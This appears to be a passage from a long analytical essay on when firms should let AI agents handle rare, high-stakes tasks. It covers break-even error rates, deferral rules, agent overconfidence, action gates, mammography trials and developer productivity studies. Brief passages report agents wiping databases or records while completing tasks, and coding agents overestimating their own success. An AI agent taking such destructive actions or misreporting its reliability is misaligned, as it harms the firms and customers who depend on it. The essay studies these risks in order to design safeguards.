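*For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail* (Carroll, 2026) describes a similar calculation in laboratories, which automate one protocol at a time from an extremely long list, starting with the most valuable. AI can lower the cost of automating a protocol, making more of the list worth automating. Coding agents could likewise write many of the firm's tests.

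*faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a series of short LessWrong posts by a pseudonymous writer, argues that as writing code gets cheaper, making sure that a change hasn't broken anything important becomes relatively more expensive. If so, validation would make up a growing share of the cost of automating a rare task.

If the agent were instead more reliable than the engineers, with an error rate of 0.1%, the firm would gain $540 per change, $450 of it from avoided damage, and would recover the cost of preparation in under three months. For a rare, high-stakes task, reducing errors is usually a much better reason to automate than saving time.

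### The case for leaving rare tasks to people

If a person has to be available however reliable the model is, there may be no threshold of reliability at which the model becomes much more useful. Developers often assume there is one. They argue that until a model is reliable enough to work without a person, the person remains the main cost and improvements to the model help only a little.

Agents get stuck more often from failing to work out what went wrong in an unfamiliar subproblem than from losing track of a long-term goal. If a firm needs a person to handle these common interruptions, that person can also do its rare tasks, for which training data are scarce and reliability matters more than speed. Improving the agent on the rare tasks would then save little, because the firm would still employ the person to handle the interruptions.

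When an agent often fails, the firm can also run it several times and pass the task to a person only if every attempt fails. Suppose an attempt costs $5, a person could do the task for $50, and an automatic check recognises a correct result. If all the attempts run at once, the cheapest combination depends on how often one succeeds:

| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts | Tasks passed to a person | Average cost |
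|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% | $21.25 |
| 60% | 2 | 16% | $18.00 |
| 70% | 2 | 9% | $14.50 |
| 80% | 2 | 4% | $12.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | $10.00 |

The cost falls smoothly as the agent becomes more reliable. At a 50% success rate, a fourth attempt would save only about $3 on average, so it is cheaper to call the person.

*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that one agent step costs roughly $0.02 to $0.55 and that an hour of human work takes an agent 50 to 120 steps. Each attempt at an hour's work therefore costs between $1 and $66, compared with $100 to $200 for a skilled person. At $66 per attempt, two attempts cost $132, which is more than a skilled person at the low end of that range.

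This strategy suits tasks whose results are easy to check and whose failures do no harm. The figures in the table also depend on attempts failing independently, but the models in the rebuilt accidents tended to repeat their harmful choices. The firm could let the agent try a database change several times on a copy, but if the copy omitted the shared test database, every attempt could pass the check and still be dangerous.

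The case for using people is stronger for tasks that come up once in 100 or 1,000 hours of work. A task that comes up once in 100 hours arises 20 times in a working year of 2,000 hours. If it takes an hour, automating it saves $1,800 a year for each full-time worker, and one worker would take about 13 years to encounter 254 natural trials. A task of the same length that comes up once in 1,000 hours arises twice a year, so the saving falls to $180 and the wait grows to about 127 years. The firm's database changes come up about once in 84 hours, which is close to the first case.

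A vendor can make a rare task worth automating by spreading the cost over many customers. A thousand firms that each make 20 database changes a month make 20,000 in total. The vendor can spread the cost of handling the database's command language, which the firms share, but not the cost of handling facts specific to one firm, such as which of its databases the live site uses.

People also need enough context to do better than the agent. An engineer who makes a database change only twice a year may have forgotten how the systems fit together, in which case the comparison should use a p_human much higher than 1%.

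### When waiting for a person is expensive

Automating some tasks loses most of its value if a person has to be ready to step in. The LessWrong post *Value of the Long Tail* guesses that a self-driving car that needed a human driver to prevent an accident on one trip in 100 would have less than 10%, and perhaps less than 1%, of the value of a car that never needed a driver. Most of the value comes from freeing the driver's time, and someone who has to be ready to take over within a second can't do anything else.

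The author met the same problem at a mortgage start-up. The company hoped to automate 90% of approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, and most of these proved tractable. But most loans had something odd about them, such as income from a side job or a former spouse on the title, though no single oddity was common. If there were 100 such oddities and each independently affected 1% of loans, 63% of loans would have at least one.

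Once a loan needed human review, the company could no longer offer an instant answer. The reviewer also had to understand the whole application to decide any part of it, since one document might be acceptable only when another was missing. Automating the other conditions therefore saved less than a proportional share of the work.

The break-even rule can include the cost of waiting. If handing a task to a person causes a delay that costs W, then

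break-even error rate = p_human + (S + W)/L

Suppose the firm's site is down at night until someone changes the database, each hour offline costs $10,000, and an engineer takes half an hour to log in. The half-hour wait makes W $5,000, which raises the break-even error rate from 1.18% to about 11.2%. The agent should then make this change, even though it should not make routine database changes, provided that the emergency doesn't greatly raise its error rate. The firm could also reduce W by keeping an engineer on call.

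Leaving the rare cases to people works much better for the firm than for the imagined car. The firm can identify a database change from the command, and most of these changes can wait until morning. A driver can't tell in advance that a pedestrian will step into the road, and can't delay responding when one does.

### Where the rule can mislead

#### An uncertain error rate

For a single action, the firm can apply the rule using only the average of the error rates it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a new agent gets 0.2% of database changes wrong and a 20% chance that it gets 5% wrong. The average is 1.16%, just below break-even, so automating would gain the firm $10 a change on average. But if the error rate is 5%, the firm would lose $1,910 a change until it noticed.

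Testing first is worth much more than that $10. If the agent got through 60 staged changes without an error, the chance that it was the bad one would fall from 20% to 1.3%, and the average error rate would fall to 0.26%. Automating would then be worth about $460 per change. The tests would cost $2,700 at half an hour each.

A commenter on *Value of the Long Tail* recommends automating only when the machine is much better than the person on every measure. This rule is too strict for ordinary edits, where an agent with a 10% error rate would still save money. Where errors would be severe, a wide margin makes sense because the firm can easily misjudge the error rates.

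#### Heavy-tailed losses

The severity L is an average, and a few enormous losses can dominate it. Suppose every bad database change costs at least $10,000, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is

(10,000/x)^a

This is a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed because the chance of a loss above x falls only slowly as x grows. The average loss is $10,000 × a/(a − 1) for a above 1, and infinite for a of 1 or less. With a = 1.25, the average is $50,000, but half of all losses are below about $17,400. Fewer than one in 130 losses exceeds $500,000, yet these losses account for 38% of the expected cost. With one bad change a month, the firm would wait about 11 years on average to see a loss that large.

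The firm's own accident records will thus probably understate the average loss. They also provide little information about a. If a were 1.1 instead of 1.25, the typical loss would rise only to about $18,800, but the average would rise to $110,000. An engineer may learn more about L by working out what the worst plausible change could destroy than by averaging the last ten accidents.

#### Ruin

An average is also a poor guide when one loss could end the business. Suppose the firm is worth $5 million, and the agent would destroy the firm in one database change out of 100,000 but otherwise did as well as the engineers. The expected loss is $50 a change, less than the $90 saved, so under the rule the firm should automate. Over ten years it would save $216,000 but run a 2.4% risk of bankruptcy.

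faul_sname describes how start-ups think about such bets. A company about to run out of money should take big risks. The founder of FedEx took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to pay a $24,000 fuel bill. A healthy company should refuse to stake a large part of its value even when the odds favour it.

One standard correction counts the loss of a fraction λ of the firm's wealth as −ln(1 − λ) instead of λ. For a firm worth $5 million, this barely changes a loss of $50,000, which counts as 1.005% instead of 1%. But losing 90% counts about 2.6 times as much as before, and losing everything counts as infinite. The infinite value is too strict to apply literally, since every firm accepts some small risk of ruin, but it shows why the firm should deal with such losses separately.

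#### Errors that nobody can undo

A reversible error costs less and leaves the firm free to change its mind. If a backup that the agent can't reach lowered the average damage from a bad database change to $2,000, the break-even error rate would rise to 5.5%, above the existing agent's 5%. The firm may therefore gain more from a better backup than from waiting for a better model, as long as the backup also covers the rare, very large losses.

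Leaving database changes to engineers for another year also costs the firm little, at most $21,600 in time, which is less than half the cost of one bad change. Automation is harder to reverse if the engineers get out of practice while the model does the work.

### When other people bear the cost

The firm may not pay for all the damage its agent does. Customers whose records disappear lose time and money and may never get compensation. If only $2,000 of each $50,000 loss falls on the firm, its own break-even error rate is 5.5%, the same as with the backup. It would gain $10 per change by using the agent, while the extra errors would cost the firm and its customers a combined $2,000 per change. The same problem can arise between an engineer and an employer.

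#### Workers who delegate too much

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses a probability d of giving a task to AI and an effort s to spend on checking the result. If w and a are the chances that the worker and the AI succeed, and φ(s) is the chance that checking catches an AI error, then

chance of success = (1 − d)w + d[a + (1 − a)φ(s)w]

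The last term covers errors that the worker catches and corrects by redoing the task. The worker's effort includes the time spent doing, checking and redoing tasks. Both the worker and the institution gain from success and lose from failure, but they differ in how they weigh these gains and losses against the worker's effort.

For any given amount of checking, the worker's net benefit changes linearly with d, the share of tasks delegated. It is therefore almost always best to delegate every task or none, and a tiny change in the worker's skill or in the AI can switch the best choice from one to the other.

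The paper's illustrative numbers show how this can hurt the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12 and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 units, the values work out as follows:

| Choice | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
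|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, if good at checking | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The last row assumes a checking skill of 1 on the paper's measure. A worker whose skill is 0.1 gains so little from checking that their best choice is to delegate without it. The institution then ends up worse off than before it had AI, even though nobody in the model is careless or mistaken about how good the AI is.

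A more reliable AI can leave an institution worse off. If doing the task by hand costs 1.3 units, an unskilled checker does it by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time but delegates it to the AI when that rate rises to 66%. The value to the institution then falls from about 7.1 to 5.2.

These numbers are illustrations, and real workers may check because they care about the result. Huang and colleagues also leave out changes over time, such as an institution changing its rules after noticing more failures. The basic mechanism is still plausible for the firm. An engineer who would lose an hour making a database change personally, but would bear little of the $50,000 cost of an agent's error, has a reason to let the agent do it.

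#### Cheap automation and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. This gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
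|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

On this account, AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. As agents take on longer and riskier tasks, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. Competition makes it rational for each firm to deploy agents without verification and keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality.

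People's ability to check the work may also decline. They learn to judge work by doing its routine parts first, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer future experts. If another AI does the checking instead, it may miss the same errors.

This is a theory about where the economy is heading, and its weakest assumption is that verification will keep taking so much human time. A script that compares customer records before and after a change, for example, takes almost none. The assumption is more convincing for ambiguous requests and for hazards that nobody has noticed.

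The incentive to skip checks doesn't depend on that forecast. Suppose the firm lets the agent make database changes and can pay $22.50 for a review that catches 80% of errors. The review prevents $2,000 of damage on average, but it saves the firm money only if the firm bears at least about $560 of each $50,000 loss. A rival that bears less than this can skip the review and charge lower prices.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such damage. Having to pay a modest share of the typical loss would be enough to make the review worthwhile for the firm here. Liability works less well for the largest losses, because a firm worth $5 million can't pay for $50 million of damage and has little financial reason to prevent the part it could never pay. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged more for agents that nobody checks, but insurers would need to estimate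 the same error rates on rare cases as the firm.

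## Letting the model handle some cases and passing on the rest

The break-even rule gave the firm a single answer for all its database changes. But some changes are riskier than others, so the firm could let the agent make the safe ones and pass the rest to an engineer. This is called deferral, and it works only if the firm can tell in advance which changes the agent is likely to get wrong.

### Chow's rule

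The engineer C. K. Chow studied this choice for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to read a character. In 1970 he published a fuller account of the best rule for deciding when to reject a character.

In terms of cost, the firm should pass a case on when the average damage from the model's errors would exceed the extra cost of using a person, including the person's own errors. If p(x) is the probability that the model gets case x wrong, and S and L are the saving and the severity from the break-even rule, that means

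p(x) × L > S + p_human × L

The threshold for p(x) is therefore the break-even error rate, applied to each case separately. It is 1.18% for the firm's database changes and at least 15% for ordinary edits.

Chow's own version gives each rejection a fixed penalty c, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The model answers only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of this threshold the probability falls. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the model answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

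Passing on uncertain cases helps less when errors are severe, because the agent must then be almost certain before it acts. For database changes, it would have to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 1.5% chance. Confirming that two groups of changes differ by that much would take nearly 8,000 trials per group.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model handles, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold for handling a case lowers coverage and should lower risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

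Suppose again that 10% of database changes involve the shared test database, and that the agent gets 41% of those wrong but only 1% of the routine ones. Engineers get 1% of both kinds wrong. The last column compares each policy with having engineers make all 20 changes a month.

| Changes passed to engineers | Coverage | Risk | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | −$38,200 |
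| The two that involve the shared database | 90% | 1% | +$1,620 |
| Two at random | 90% | 5% | −$34,380 |
| Two routine ones | 90% | 5.4% | −$38,380 |

The last three policies have the same coverage, so the whole difference between them comes from which changes the agent passes on.

Deferring more cases has diminishing returns, even when the model's confidence is accurate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's finding that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the threshold. Cases right at a threshold t have an error probability of t, so passing on 100 more of them prevents 100t errors. Passing on 100 shared-database changes would prevent about 41 of the agent's errors, compared with about one for 100 routine changes.

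### Training the model and the hand-over rule together

Chow's rule applies to a fixed model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the hand-over rule together, using records of an expert's decisions and the correct answers. The system's loss is the model's loss on the cases it handles plus the expert's loss on the cases it passes on. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the expert's loss to include a fixed charge for each case, like the firm's $90 for an engineer's hour.

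If all mistakes cost the same and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model. Mozannar and Sontag teach this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example,

loss = −ln q(correct answer) − e × ln q(defer)

where q is the probability that the model gives to an option, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, on some kind of case, the best answer is right 70% of the time and the expert 90%. The loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and deferral a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47%. It therefore defers.

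Joint training matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. Training it with the hand-over rule lets it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A large model that can learn both groups gains less from joint training.

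The firm would struggle to use this method on database changes. Its engineers make 240 changes a year and get about two or three wrong, which is far too few mistakes for a model to learn where engineers tend to go wrong. An engineer may also know facts that the model never sees, such as which database the live site uses, and the model would have to learn when those facts matter without having them.

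### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, where more than one answer is plausible, and the other is novelty, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as the case lying in a region with little or no training data.

A model's probabilities can be a poor way to detect unfamiliar cases. A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the answers it knows, so it can give one of them a high probability even when the case resembles nothing in its training data. For example, an agent that has learned to treat any database with "test" in its name as safe to wipe may be very confident about wiping a shared database with "test" in its name.

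#### Gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how accuracy changes for different groups when a model declines its least confident cases. They used five data sets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the answer, such as a water background in photographs of waterbirds. Declining more cases raised average accuracy on all five, but did much less for the group with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

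When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model's accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to 50%, and its accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model declined more cases. Results were mixed on the other three data sets, including one of chest X-rays. The worst group in the X-ray data was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest drain, an example of the hidden stratification described earlier.

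An invented example shows how accuracy can fall. Each case gets a score equal to the model's confidence if the model is right, and minus its confidence if the model is wrong. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1.5 in a common group and −0.25 in a rare one. The model defers every case where its confidence is below 1.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
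| Accuracy without deferral | 93% | 40% |
| Share of cases the model keeps | 70% | 33% |
| Accuracy on the cases it keeps | 99% | 32% |
| Model's errors before deferral, as a share of all cases | 6.7% | 60% |
| Model's errors after deferral, as a share of all cases | 0.6% | 23% |

In the rare group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its wrong answers tend to be more confident than its right ones. Deferring low-confidence cases therefore removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions of this general shape, deferral raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

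Deferral can reduce total errors even when the model is less accurate on the cases it keeps. In this example, if people get the deferred cases right, deferral prevents 62% of the model's errors in the rare group and 91% in the common group. The rare group therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors than it did before deferral.

Jones and colleagues got better results from worst-group training, which requires group labels. It made accuracy similar across groups before the model deferred any cases, and deferring cases then improved accuracy for every group.

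Sometimes a model's high uncertainty about a rare group is appropriate, and it passes most of that group's cases to people. This is safer, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that it isn't neutral, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) limits the error rate in each group, and acknowledges that groups with higher error rates then get fewer answers from the model. If the people who take over are slow or overworked, those groups get worse service.

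Choosing another measure of confidence may not solve this. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that match images to text, with thresholds set so that the models answered about 80% of cases. The usual score is the gap between the model's top two answers. With this score, on photographs of birds, the share of cases answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Using the strength of the top answer alone narrowed this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second set of images, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points.

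#### Language models and agents

Language models can state their confidence in words, but these statements have not proved reliable in tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models questions they should decline to answer, including ones with false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average. Those models are now old, but the four tested on SimpleQA in 2026 were also overconfident.

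In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks. After each attempt, a second agent running the same model inspected the proposed change and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column shows how well those estimates ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

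| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The ranking scores matter more than the inflated averages for deciding which tasks to pass on. A standard correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average overconfidence, but it doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the same tasks would still go to people first. If the estimates for successes and failures followed normal curves of equal width, then at a ranking score of 0.58, passing on the least promising half of the tasks would raise the success rate on the rest from 35% to only about 40%.

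Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. It also improved the ranking score to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, though with 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. The cost of each check rose from $0.23 to $0.52. Consulting several models may not help much. When the three models predicted success or failure before starting, they agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

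A model's stated confidence is also hard to use during a long run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models for up to 50 steps and found that their stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate on familiar kinds of task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent in a text-based simulation for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and letting the agent act only when confident gave better results than it had before the training. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able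 to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

All of this concerns the chance that an agent completes a task, but the firm needs to know the chance that it causes severe harm. The harmful-success tests showed that agents can complete a task and destroy something on the way, so an agent could correctly predict success and still be about to wipe the customer records.

### Routing by kind of action

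The firm can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by passing every action of a certain kind to a person. For example, a program in front of the production database could hold each change until an engineer takes over, however confident the agent is.

This gives up the $1,620 a month the firm could gain from perfect deferral, but it avoids the cost of imperfect deferral. Each shared-database change the agent wrongly keeps costs the firm $19,910 on average (40% of $50,000, less the $90 saved). With two such changes a month, the agent would have to pass on at least 96% of them for deferral by confidence to break even, even if it never passed on a routine change by mistake.

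To route cases by kind, the firm must recognise which kinds are dangerous. A filter that looked for delete commands would have missed the rebuilt version of the Replit accident, where running the tests wiped the records. A gate on the database would be more likely to stop it, because the tests have to connect to the database to do damage. But a gate covers only the systems that someone thought to put it on.

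The two methods can work together. The firm could send all database changes to engineers and let the agent pass on ordinary edits only when its confidence is low, since these edits are numerous, mistakes in them do little harm, and their threshold is much higher. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) gives a related reason for separate thresholds. When a model's probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and a threshold for each class of data can do better.

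#### Expensive safeguards for a few actions

The firm could also pass its dangerous actions to a slower, more expensive and more reliable AI system. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that most of the available safety benefit may come from using such systems for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Because the extra spending applies to so few actions, this answers the objection that competitors will undercut any company that spends heavily on safety.

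If a share b of actions costs m times as much as usual, and all actions otherwise cost the same, total cost rises by

b × (m − 1)

Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive therefore adds 9.9% to the total cost. The increase grows in proportion to the share of actions affected. It is about 20% for the firm's database changes, which are 0.2% of its actions, and would be 99% for 1% of actions. Applying the safeguard to every irreversible action, which Anthropic estimates are 0.8% of tool calls, would add 79%.

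The safeguard may be worth paying for even if it raises the cost of an action by a large percentage. If an action normally costs the firm 10 cents in computing, the safeguard raises the cost of a database change to $10, but the agent's errors on such a change cost $2,500 on average.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated* asked whether the top few per cent of tasks were ranked by risk or by the capability of the model. The reply gave work on a production database as an example of a task where reliability matters most. That task is easy to recognise, and Gooen suggests designing work so that more such tasks are easy to recognise, as companies do by letting only a few trusted employees use the bank account.

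Gooen concedes that the plan fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect this. If harm were spread evenly over all the firm's actions, a perfect safeguard on 0.2% of them would prevent only 0.2% of the harm. The rebuilt accidents partly support his view, because harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. But the dangerous situations often involved ordinary actions, and an expensive system can't help with an action that nobody thought to send to it.

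### Breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides better measurements of deferral than software does. Cancers are rare, at about six per 1,000 women screened, and missing one is serious. Doctors later diagnose many of the missed cancers between screening rounds, as "interval cancers". In many European programmes two radiologists read every examination, so AI can save them a lot of time.

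#### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier trial results showing that AI cut the number of readings by 44% and raised cancer detection by 29%. Sending every examination to one reader would cut readings by 50%, so nearly nine in ten examinations must have had a single reader.

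The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper end was narrowly within the 20% limit. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, attributes the 12% difference to AI, but the two groups had only about 82 and 93 interval cancers, so chance could easily explain it.

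Because the assignment was random, the trial is strong evidence that this way of working saves a lot of reading without a large increase in missed cancers. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show that AI can clear women by itself.

#### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software labelled an examination only when its confidence was high. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest to the radiologists without a label. If a radiologist judged an examination normal that the software had marked highly suspicious, the software alerted them.

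Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women for further tests with or without AI. The AI's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, so the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the viewer. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase depends on the correction.

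PRAIM shows that many radiologists with different equipment can use such a system in ordinary practice. It doesn't yet show how many cancers they missed, because counting interval cancers takes two to three years of follow-up.

#### Normal images that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination it tagged as normal without a radiologist reading it. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

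The higher detection comes from the alerts, which led to 204 diagnoses. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, which they would have missed if they had left those images unread. A programme could keep the alerts and still have radiologists read every examination.

To apply Chow's rule, someone has to decide whether the cancers found in those readings justify the radiologists' time and the worry that callbacks cause. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, two radiologists would spend about 126 hours on these examinations for each cancer found. They also called back 68 women for each cancer, compared with about seven across the whole study.

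The software's true error rate is probably higher than one in 5,800, because that figure leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed. The tag may have made the radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. This difference is borderline statistically significant, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain it.

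This was a calculation on past data, and the results of real automatic clearing could differ. Removing the tagged examinations would raise the cancer rate in the set left for radiologists from about six to 14 per 1,000, which might make them more likely to spot cancers.

The threshold for clearing an examination can also become unsuitable when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. If nobody reads the images that the software clears, a programme may not notice such a change until the missed cancers appear. Radiologists would therefore need to keep reading a random sample of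 the cleared images.

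## What studies of software teams show about speed and defects

Studies of software teams have measured the time saved much better than the harm done, whereas the breast cancer screening studies counted both the readings saved and the cancers found or missed. The software studies time developers or count the code written, and most track errors only through rough signs, such as how often someone undoes a change.

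### Timing developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, according to *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents (Bhati, 2026). METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had sped them up, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026).

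That trial tested tools that are now old. In August 2025, METR began another with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero change.

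METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take ten hours either way. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%, but if the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the trial would find no effect.

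Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also said that the quality of the finished work depended on whether they could use AI, so the times being compared weren't always for equivalent work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back from the study. They had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. The task's result was also easy to measure, and a failed attempt had minor consequences.

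METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work. The answers can differ because AI leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data. For the invented firm's decision, time counts as saved only if the firm would otherwise have paid for it. The 2025 trial is also a good reason to be cautious about self-reported productivity.

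### From code written to software released

Field studies cover far more people than these trials, but they measure output instead of timing tasks. They usually count commits (saved sets of related code changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review) and releases (versions packaged for users).

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

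| Output after adopting AI, relative to the comparison | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 1.30 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.20 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.23 times |
| Finished work | 1.3 times (releases) | No significant change (resolved issues) |

The figures for GitHub are higher partly because they add up the effects of three generations of tools on people who chose to use them. Chen and Stratton measure the effect of agents on a whole firm, including employees who may not use them. In both studies, the gain is smaller for finished work than for writing code. Chen and Stratton rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into use.

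Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, the output of a stage is

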